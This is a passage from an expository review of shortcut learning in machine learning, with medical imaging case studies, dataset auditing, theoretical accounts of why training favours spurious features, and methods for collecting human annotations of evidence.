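| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
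| Similar on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient and process variables | 0.52 |

On the last test set, the model did no better than guessing. Many fairness audits would check only age and sex, and that check would have found almost nothing wrong.

The model was weak, however. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, condensed the network's output into ten numbers and fitted a simple classifier to those. These steps could easily erase a hairline crack but would preserve the overall look of a scanner's images. The training set also had only 572 pictures with fractures. They also applied the matching test to a stronger network, which Gale and colleagues had trained on emergency patients in Adelaide, Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That network first located the hip joint and then examined it at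 high resolution, and it was trained on more fractures with better labels. The Adelaide data had fewer recorded variables to match on, so the test was less demanding, but the result shows that a fracture detector need not depend on such cues.

Whether a patient's recent fall is a spurious feature here depends on the task. A fall is useful information for a system that estimates fracture risk on its own. But a radiologist who wants an independent reading of the image already knows about the fall, and may count it twice if the model's score also reflects it. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient variables as if the two were independent, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A model that learned from both together, and could therefore account for the overlap, reached 0.86.

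### Chest drains

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied a network trained on ChestX-ray14, the NIH collection that also supplied the negatives for the COVID-19 detectors. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether a drain was visible in each pneumothorax case in the test set.

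A drain was present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, in line with published results, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When the network predicted a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if a drain was present and 60% if not.

In the test set, 80% of the pictures with a pneumothorax show a drain, so a classifier that detected only drains would have a sensitivity of 0.80. If 5% of the pictures without a pneumothorax also showed a drain, a figure chosen only for illustration, its specificity would be 0.95.

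- Over all cases, its AUC is (0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875, about the same as the real network's.
- For treated patients, the sensitivity is 1 and the AUC is 0.975.
- For untreated patients, the sensitivity is 0 and the AUC is 0.475, slightly worse than guessing.

The overall score is so high because treated patients make up four fifths of the positive cases. If every group is compared with the same negatives, the overall AUC is the average of the groups' AUCs, weighted by their size:

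AUC = p · AUC(drain) + (1 − p) · AUC(no drain),

where p is the share of positive cases with a drain. At p = 0.8, even a total failure on untreated patients costs little. (The network's reported figures would give 0.91 by this formula instead of 0.87, so the researchers probably did not compute all three on exactly the same pictures.)

Missing a pneumothorax is more dangerous in patients without a drain, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Someone with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated, so a computer that finds the pneumothorax adds nothing. In an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains, the relevant figure is 0.77. Testing at another hospital would not necessarily reveal the model's reliance on drains, because hospitals everywhere use them to treat pneumothorax. Zech and colleagues had warned in 2018 that a model relying on common medical practice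 might transfer well and still be of little clinical use.

The real network did not rely on drains alone, since it scored well above chance on untreated patients. Reliance on drains also may not explain the whole gap between 0.94 and 0.77. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more accurate for pictures with drains, and a pneumothorax without a drain may be harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) strengthened the case that networks use drains as a shortcut. In two chest X-ray datasets, its networks were more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was present, both in patients with the condition and in patients without it. A difference in how visible the disease is cannot easily explain the result for patients who don't have it. The most direct test would be to remove the drain from a picture and leave everything else unchanged.

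ChestX-ray14 is still in use. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, cautions that positive labels on images taken after treatment affect how to interpret results on the dataset. It therefore repeats its main experiment on a collection in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax.

The radiologist in the drain study labeled the suspected shortcut instead of outlining the evidence a human would use. Each picture needs only a yes-or-no answer, and only the test set has to be labeled. The labels work for any classifier and don't require interpreting an attribution map. They divide the pictures into groups like those in Waterbirds, with the drain in place of the water background. Training methods that try to remove the shortcut can also use these groups.

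Someone still has to suspect the drain first, and here the idea came from reading through the mistakes, which works only if the reader spots a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to automate part of this work. They clustered the pneumothorax images by the network's internal description of each one, taken just before its final answer. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors and in 17% of those in a cluster with many. The method helped little on a collection of bone and joint X-rays, where metal implants were almost equally common in both clusters (29% and 26%).

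Poor performance on one group does not always indicate a shortcut, either. The Adelaide hip-fracture network that passed the matching test found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures are hard to see, which is enough to explain the difference without a misleading cue.

### Ink and rulers on skin

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious spot with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affected a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. It compared photographs of 130 spots, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, taken before and after the skin next to them was marked. Comparing each spot with itself came close to a counterfactual edit, in which only the ink would change.

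| Pictures | Melanomas found | Benign moles correctly cleared | False alarms among 107 moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| With ink, cropped to the spot | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |

Ink on the skin more than tripled the classifier's false alarms. Cropping out the ink left fewer false alarms than for unmarked skin, so something else around the spots may also have misled the classifier, or the closer view may have helped it.

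The researchers suggested that ink had been more common on melanomas in the training pictures, but did not show this. In a different collection of 12,563 skin pictures, *Global Saliency* (2019) counted ink on 58% of melanomas and 48% of moles. Ink was even more common on two other diagnoses, at 74% and 76%. How useful ink is to a classifier therefore depends on which diagnoses it has to separate.

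Rulers had a similar effect. In a study summarised by Physician's Weekly, Julia Winkler, Katharina Sies and colleagues superimposed scale bars on skin images. Four of the bars made the classifier mistake more benign spots for melanomas, reducing the share it correctly labelled benign to between 0% and 43.9%.

### Auditing a dataset before training

All of these researchers began with a trained network, but it is possible to look for likely shortcuts earlier by auditing the dataset. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method from researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It computes two quantities for each recorded attribute of the images, such as the patient's age or the year of the scan.

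Utility measures how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y. It is their mutual information,

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. If knowing A doesn't help, the utility is zero. The published scores also include a correction for the number of categories.

Detectability measures how well a network can read the attribute from the picture. A scanner that goes with a disease is no danger if its pictures look like everyone else's. The procedure has four steps:

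1. Split the dataset into several parts and hold one back.
2. Train a network on the other parts to predict the attribute from the picture.
3. Record its predictions Â for the part held back, and repeat until every picture has a prediction.
4. Compute the mutual information between the true attribute and the predictions, MI(A; Â).

One complication is that a network can infer the attribute from the disease itself. If melanomas are more common in older people, a network could guess a patient's age partly by recognising melanomas, without finding any separate sign of age. When the disease affects the image, Drenkow and colleagues therefore train one network on malignant cases and another on benign ones, so that neither can use the diagnosis to predict the attribute.

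They applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin pictures, with the task of separating malignant from benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

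The greatest risks came from the year and the original size of the picture, which probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. Networks could recover the original size even though the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions before the audit. Skin colour was fairly detectable, but using it would not help a network predict malignancy in this dataset. Similarly, the finding that networks can detect a patient's race from an X-ray does not by itself show that they rely on it.

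To estimate how much accuracy a classifier could lose from an attribute with a utility as small as 0.05, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images and set how often it agreed with the label to give it a chosen utility. They trained a classifier on these images and tested it on others in which the mark always pointed to the wrong label. At the utilities observed for the real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough worst case, because the mark is easy to see and the test completely reverses its relationship to the label.

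Some evidence suggests that the two quantities identify the right attributes. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, used planted artifacts and hundreds of trained models, and reliably identified artifacts that were almost invisible to people. But an audit measures correlations in the data, not whether a network relies on them, and it can't distinguish spurious features from core ones. For example, a tumour's irregular border would score high on both quantities even though it is relevant to the diagnosis.

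Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would have found the chest drains automatically. But it would have needed a record of which images showed a drain, and a radiologist had to create that record by hand for the ChestX-ray14 test set. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects more generally that checks based on recorded attributes miss any image property that nobody recorded.

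## Why does training favour shortcuts?

Training sometimes favours a spurious feature because it improves predictions. If pneumonia is hard to see on an X-ray, knowing the hospital lowers the average error, which standard training minimises. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regression, relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on in-distribution data. This can't fully explain shortcuts on Waterbirds, where the bird alone determines the label. Most of the theory therefore deals with tasks in which the core feature always predicts the label correctly, yet training still produces a shortcut.

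### A worked example with two features

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) reduces the problem to two numbers per example, a core feature x_c and a spurious feature x_s. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature always equals y. The spurious feature equals 3y in 95% of examples (the majority) and −3y in the other 5% (the minority). These sizes and percentages are one choice among many.

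A linear classifier computes the score f = w_c·x_c + w_s·x_s and answers with its sign. The product m = y·f is the example's margin, which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. Logistic regression minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−m)). Gradient descent does this by starting from zero weights and repeatedly moving each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each example pushes the weight w_j by

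y · x_j · 1/(1 + e^m).

At the start every margin is zero, so the last factor is 1/2 for all examples. The average pushes are

- core weight: 1/2 · 1 = 0.5
- spurious weight: 1/2 · 3 · (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35.

After one step of size η, the weights are 0.5η and 1.35η. Multiplying them by the features gives the margins.

| Examples | From the core feature | From the spurious feature | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
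| Majority (95%) | +0.5η | +4.05η | +4.55η |
| Minority (5%) | +0.5η | −4.05η | −3.55η |

The classifier gets every minority example wrong, although a perfect feature was available from the start. The size of the spurious feature counts twice, because a larger feature gets a larger weight update and then multiplies the resulting weight. If a spurious feature has size B and agrees with the label with probability p, the classifier misclassifies the minority after the first step whenever B²(2p − 1) > 1. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a stricter condition, B(2p − 1) > 1, under which the spurious weight itself gets the larger first update. In this example, B(2p − 1) is 2.7. In the paper's simulations of a similar linear model, the learned behaviour depended on whether this condition held.

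### Would longer training repair it?

In this example it would. When a linear rule can fit every training example, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly turns towards the largest-margin solution. This is the classifier whose smallest margin is as large as possible for weights of a fixed overall length. The smallest margin in the example is

w_c − 3|w_s|,

and any spurious weight, positive or negative, reduces it. The best choice is therefore w_s = 0. A single minority example would be enough for this result.

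With a step size of 0.1, the classifier gets the minority examples right after somewhat more than 200 steps, but it relies on the spurious feature for much longer. Majority examples raise the spurious weight and minority examples lower it. These effects cancel once the majority's margin exceeds the minority's by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. That difference equals 6w_s, so the spurious weight settles near 0.49 instead of shrinking to zero. The core weight keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time, so the spurious feature's contribution falls to a fifth of the core feature's after about 36,000 steps and to a tenth after about 57 million.

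Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear classifiers. The ratio of the two contributions falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, and it falls more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger. They call this cause of failure a statistical skew. To isolate it in neural networks, they took a set of images in which the spurious feature matched the label half the time, and duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the largest-margin solution, but the networks still became more sensitive to the spurious feature.

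### Gradients fade once examples are fitted

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) also slows the learning of the core feature. It falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.05 at a margin of 3 and less than 0.01 at a margin of 5. Every majority example contains the core feature, but once the spurious feature has given an example a large margin, that example adds little to the gradient for any weight. In the worked example, the magnitude of the gradient for the core weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.09 within 40 steps. By then, nearly half of it comes from the minority, which makes up 5% of the examples.

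If the spurious feature were right on every example, there would be no minority examples to reduce the model's reliance on it. The spurious feature would contribute nine times as much as the core feature after the first training step, and that ratio would stay the same however long training lasted.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation: frequent features reduce the gradient available for learning rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

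dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0,

that is, if strengthening one feature weakens the response to the other. They prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when learning couples them. The proof covers two classes and networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their parameters.

One of their experiments used points in a plane that formed two interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network barely used the vertical coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard methods of discouraging overfitting changed this.

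If fading gradients cause shortcut learning, keeping the network from becoming too confident should reduce it. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the network's outputs and tested it on recognising blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. In a second experiment, on coloured digits, the penalised network still learned the misleading colour, but it also learned the shapes and usually relied on them for its answer. The tests support the mechanism, but the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each class on CelebA and used the test data to tune it on the digits.

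Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that gradient starvation can protect against overfitting when the dominant features are also reliable on new data.

### Large networks can memorise the exceptions

The worked example has only two features, but a photograph contains thousands of incidental details that a network could use to recognise it individually. We can model these details with 1,000 training examples, 50 of them in the minority, by giving each example its own feature, which equals 30 for that example and 0 for all others. The value 30 is roughly the length of a random noise vector with 900 dimensions, each about as large as the core feature. Adding these features substantially changes the largest-margin solution, scaled so that the smallest training margin is 1.

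| Examples | Core | Spurious | Private | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, training | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Minority, training | 0.23 | −0.63 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Majority, new | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Minority, new | 0.23 | −0.63 | 0 | −0.41 |

The classifier fits all 1,000 training examples but gets every new minority example wrong. More training cannot help, because training approaches this solution. Training favours it because it achieves the same smallest margin with shorter weights. A classifier that used only the core feature would need a weight of 1, which has a squared length of 1. The solution in the table has a squared length of only 0.23, because a small spurious weight is enough for most examples and only 50 need much memorising. If the private features had size 10 instead of 30, memorising would require larger weights. The core feature would then contribute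 0.67 and the spurious feature 0.30, so the classifier would get new minority examples right.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose that large networks tend towards the solution that memorises the fewest examples. In their analysis the core feature is noisy, so a classifier that uses it must memorise a share of the whole dataset, while one that uses a cleaner spurious feature must memorise only the minority of examples where that feature points to the wrong label. They prove that when the majority is at least 2,000 times the size of the minority, and several conditions on the noise hold, a large enough linear model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. In a similar setting, a small model's worst-group error stays below one quarter.

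In experiments on CelebA that gave rare groups extra weight in training, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training picture had more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% among small models and 42.4% among models that fitted every training picture. Under standard training, without the extra weight, small and large models alike did badly on the worst group. Size was therefore not the original cause of the shortcut, but it made the shortcut worse by letting networks satisfy the reweighted objective through memorisation.

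Nagarajan and colleagues show that the core feature need not be noisy. In image data, they found that separating more examples takes longer weights, even when the images determine the labels completely. A classifier can therefore use the spurious feature for the majority and much shorter core weights to fit the few minority images. They call this a geometric skew. If r is the length of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the length needed for all examples, then with a spurious feature of size 1 the largest-margin solution satisfies

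1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

At r = 0.01, the spurious weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the spurious feature lowers the margin by at least 1.6. A training example with a margin of 1 would then be misclassified. As r approaches 1, the upper bound forces the spurious weight towards zero. The researchers observed that the required length grows with the number of images but did not explain why.

A model can learn to rely on a shortcut even when it has fewer parameters than training examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One core feature always predicted the label, one spurious feature was ten times as large but predicted the label correctly only 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. The model fitted all the training examples. But on test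 data where the spurious feature was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes through the training data. It classified about 90% of test examples correctly when the spurious feature agreed with the label, and about 30% when it did not.

Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the minority is small enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the spurious feature is large enough. Weights built from the minority's noise raise the minority's margins in proportion to the number of dimensions d, but disturb other examples only in proportion to √d. Their result is consistent with that of Sagawa and colleagues if the model only needs enough capacity to memorise the minority, which can be far less than it would need to memorise the whole dataset.

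Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to training that seeks the largest margin. In the two-feature case, giving every example the same margin instead would require w_c + 3w_s = w_c − 3w_s, so the spurious weight w_s would have to be zero. They prove a similar result for their linear task with fewer features than examples. In their tests on images and text, loss functions that discourage very large margins also reduced shortcuts.

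### Simple features crowd out complex ones

In the worked example, both features are equally simple, and training favours the spurious one because it is larger. Real features also differ in complexity. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. A feature is simplest if one threshold separates the classes, and more complex if the two classes alternate in bands along its range.

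One experiment trained four image networks on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to classify the picture. The networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digits, and replacing the vehicles at random had no effect on their output. They ignored the vehicles even though one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

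The preference persisted when the simple feature was less reliable. In another dataset, one feature needed only a single threshold but predicted the label correctly just 95% of the time, while others had seven alternating bands and were always correct. Fully connected networks scored about 95% on new data, and randomising the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. When trained without that feature, the same networks reached 100%. The simple feature therefore lowered their accuracy even on an in-distribution test, where shortcuts are usually described as performing well.

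These results seem to conflict with the margin argument, because the networks did not use the complex features even though combining them with the simple one would have given a larger margin. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that the two can be reconciled because the theorems about large margins concern the features a network computes internally, where the margin can be large even if it is small between the original inputs. In a linear classifier these two margins are the same, so the margin argument is better supported for linear classifiers than for deep networks.

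Simplicity is hard to define for ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier studies used partly artificial datasets because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Researchers also use "simple" for properties that do not reduce to one another, such as being visible in averages or changing slowly across the input. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, raises the possibility that networks just learn the most frequent patterns, and that these happen to look simple.

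*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the total description includes a rule and corrections for the labels it fails to predict. The simpler the rule, the shorter its description. Correcting a rule that is right 95% of the time takes about 0.29 bits per example, so a perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe gives a shorter total after about 3,500 examples. More data should therefore move a learner from simple shortcuts to complex core features. It can also have the opposite effect if a complex but unreliable feature shortens the total description. Networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark. However, the networks that Shah and colleagues tested kept to the 95% feature despite having enough data to learn the complex ones, and it is unclear how the two results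 fit together.

### Predictive features and available features

Several of these explanations mix two properties of a feature that Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is the probability that the feature indicates the correct label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. The researchers changed availability by making the feature larger or by hiding it behind further transformations.

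They compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier.

The subtraction matters because, when neither feature is always right, even the best classifier may use the less predictive one somewhat. The core feature was right 90% of the time. Networks relied too much on the other feature when it was equally predictive but more available, and when it was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers. In pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, a ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does.

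Hermann and colleagues then applied the test to Waterbirds images, keeping the bird 99% predictive and varying how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell much faster than it would for the best classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on these images. But availability is harder to separate from predictivity in a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of availability rose as the spurious correlation grew stronger.

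Linear models avoid shortcut bias only under some conditions. They showed little of it in these experiments, and Hermann and colleagues prove that a very wide two-layer network has no such bias if it is linear but has some if it uses a common nonlinear unit, the ReLU. However, the linear model that Puli and colleagues trained failed badly. The data probably explain the difference. Hermann and colleagues used noisy features and enough examples that no linear rule would normally fit everything, so training had one best solution, and a smaller weight could cancel a feature's larger size. Puli and colleagues used data that many linear rules could fit perfectly, and there the size of a feature affected which rule training selected.

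### The same training can produce different shortcuts

Broadly, on these accounts, a network relies more on a spurious feature when the feature is easy to use and few examples contradict it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained in the same way often have different defects, which these accounts alone would not predict. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on an in-distribution test but behave differently elsewhere.

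An epidemic shows how models that fit the same data can make different predictions. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.25 and D = 20. Early case counts cannot distinguish the two, but in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once and the second with 48%.

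Training may leave undetermined which features a network uses. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. Across the 50 networks, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test pictures and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions, where accuracy averaged 19.7%. A network's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Ten networks for detecting eye disease also differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test.

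Researchers trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. They checked whether each version rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions, although all of them scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. The data and the design allowed the models to use the link between occupation and gender as a shortcut, but chance helped determine how far each one relied on it. A finding about one trained network may therefore not hold for another trained by the same procedure.

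### Where shortcuts sit, and whether scale removes them

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts were spread across the whole network rather than stored in one layer. It compared networks trained on clean data with networks trained on data containing a spurious correlation, and estimated how much each layer contributed to the drop in accuracy. Early layers contributed mainly by encoding the spurious feature, and later layers mainly by losing the core feature. The balance varied with the dataset and the network's design, so no single layer is always the right one to repair.

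Results from other kinds of data also point to early layers. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested how changing the background noise affects networks that classify sounds from one or a few examples per class. In one convolutional network, accuracy was already 5 to 10 percentage points lower on unfamiliar backgrounds when the classifier used only the first layer's output. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that shortcuts covering the whole image left different traces across the layers than shortcuts confined to one spot, and suggests that the image-wide kind needs less processing to detect. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) found that individual neurons only partly separate shortcut features from other features, to a degree that depends on the type of network.

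Larger models and pretraining (first training on a broad collection of data) help in some respects. D'Amour and colleagues compared their ResNet-50 networks with a larger model pretrained on about 300 million images. The larger model's accuracy was 52.0% on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with 25.9% for the ResNet-50 networks. On the pixelated pictures it was 55.5%, compared with 19.7%. But copies of the larger model that differed only in their final training varied more on ObjectNet than the ResNet-50 networks did (a standard deviation of 0.5 points against 0.2), though they varied less on the pixelated pictures. Hermann and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet were still sensitive to the availability of the background. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that take both pictures and text on 124 spurious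 patterns, and found that even the best models of the time often relied on them.

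## How is human evidence collected and compared with a model's?

One way to look for the shortcut a particular network has learned is to ask people which parts of an input justify the label, then check whether the network's output depends on the same parts. People can record their evidence in several forms, which differ in cost and in the shortcuts they can reveal.

### Marking the evidence in an input

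For text, people usually mark words. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to highlight words and phrases in a movie review that gave reasons to see or not see the film. One sample highlight was "the romance was enchanting". Highlighting added a modest amount of time because annotators had to read the review anyway to classify it. Three of the four annotators took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as when they only chose a label, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long.

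The instructions asked annotators to highlight enough evidence to make a convincing case, not all of it. Annotators may therefore have left good evidence unmarked in these reviews, so a model that uses an unmarked word has not necessarily taken a shortcut. For this reason, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human evidence, includes some test data in which people marked all the evidence.

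The comparison also depends on the rules for marking. In e-SNLI, a version of the SNLI collection with marked words, annotators could mark only the hypothesis when the label was neutral. A classifier that took the shortcut of ignoring the premise could therefore agree with them perfectly on those examples. Some labels leave nothing to mark. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) includes a set of Wikipedia comments in which people highlighted personal attacks, so the evidence that a comment contains no attack is a lack of highlights.

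For images, people can trace the object's outline, which is slow, or draw a box around it, which is quicker but includes things that are not evidence. *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024) studies a smile classifier whose training data linked smiling to hair colour. A box around the eyes and mouth also contained the nose and cheeks, where hair often falls, so a classifier could still use the hair inside the box.

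Eye trackers record where people look without asking them to mark anything, but large collections are expensive. Where people look also depends on their task, and someone viewing a picture freely may look at whatever is most eye-catching. In *Learning What and Where to Attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) compared maps of mouse movements during free viewing, a cheap substitute for gaze, with maps of the parts that people had chosen as most informative for recognising the object. They used each type of map to decide which parts of a picture to reveal, then gave 120 other people 550 milliseconds to decide whether it showed an animal. Accuracy peaked when 40% of the chosen parts were visible, which was 6% of all pixels. With the free-viewing maps, it did not peak until the whole picture was visible.

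The more informative maps came from ClickMe, an online game. The player sees a labelled picture and moves the mouse over its most informative parts. A network receives only the areas around the cursor's path. The round ends when the network recognises the object or after seven seconds, and faster rounds earn more points. In eight months, 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet pictures. Linsley and colleagues found no sign that players had learned to reveal what helps a network instead of what helps a person. The 200 most active players were no more successful in the second half of their rounds than in the first, and on ten test pictures the maps agreed well with those from an earlier game between two people.

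In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave people a blurred picture and a question about it, and had them sharpen the parts they needed by rubbing with the mouse. People who didn't know the answer sometimes stopped too soon. For example, someone asked how many players were visible might sharpen two and miss a third. To find the best version of the task, Das and colleagues had other people answer the questions from the partly sharpened pictures.

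| What the person sharpening the picture had | Correct answers by other people |
|---|---|
| Blurred picture and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture, question and answer | 78.7% |
| The same, plus the original picture | 71.2% |
| (Original picture, nothing blurred) | 80.0% |

Seeing the original made the task harder, probably because people then had to imagine what someone without it would need.

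### Judging what a model has learned

Annotation can also start from the features a model has learned. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) used a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because single units near the output of such networks often respond to something a person can recognise. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, it selected the five units that contributed most to the class score. Workers saw the five pictures that activated a unit most strongly, maps of where the activation came from, and copies of the pictures altered to increase the activation. Five workers then voted on whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background.

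The altered copies helped when a map was ambiguous. One map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) develops other ways to identify what a network has detected in the areas a map highlights.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, based on five pictures per feature. Singla and Feizi then automatically applied each vote to the 65 training pictures of the class that activated the unit most. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, a second group of workers confirmed that the maps still highlighted the same thing in the pictures that activated the unit least among those 65. The method does not require anyone to suspect a feature beforehand, but it may miss features that have no particular place in a picture, such as a person's gender.

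Lee and colleagues asked people a single question about each of a model's attribution maps. For Waterbirds, the question was whether the strong highlight was mainly on the bird. Two people judged each map, and the researchers set aside maps on which the two disagreed. Answering this question takes much less work than drawing an outline, but the answer applies only to one model's map and is only as reliable as that map.

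The simplest annotation is a label for a suspected feature, like the radiologist's record of chest drains. Such labels are hard to design when nobody has a particular feature in mind. Lee and colleagues point out that irrelevant areas are often too varied to sort into categories.

### Agreement between people and the human ceiling

Researchers also measure how closely people agree with one another, because a model cannot reasonably be expected to match people more closely than that. In the movie-review study, one annotator marked about 5 passages per review and another about 11. Of the first annotator's passages, 91% overlapped with something marked by at least one other person, but only 40% of the second annotator's passages overlapped with something the first had marked. One annotator even marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to see a film, while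 another marked part of the same passage as a reason not to.

Two people who mark words at random will agree on many of them. If each marks 10% of the words, they agree on 82% on average, mostly on words that neither marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share expected by chance. It is 0 for random marking and 1 for perfect agreement. DeYoung and colleagues report values from 0.62 to 0.85 for six of their datasets. For three of these, they compared each annotator with the majority vote of a group that included the same annotator, which makes agreement look somewhat higher.

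For images, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation. Das and colleagues shrank each map to 14 by 14 cells and ranked the cells by their scores. With n cells, and d_i the difference between the two ranks of cell i, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)).

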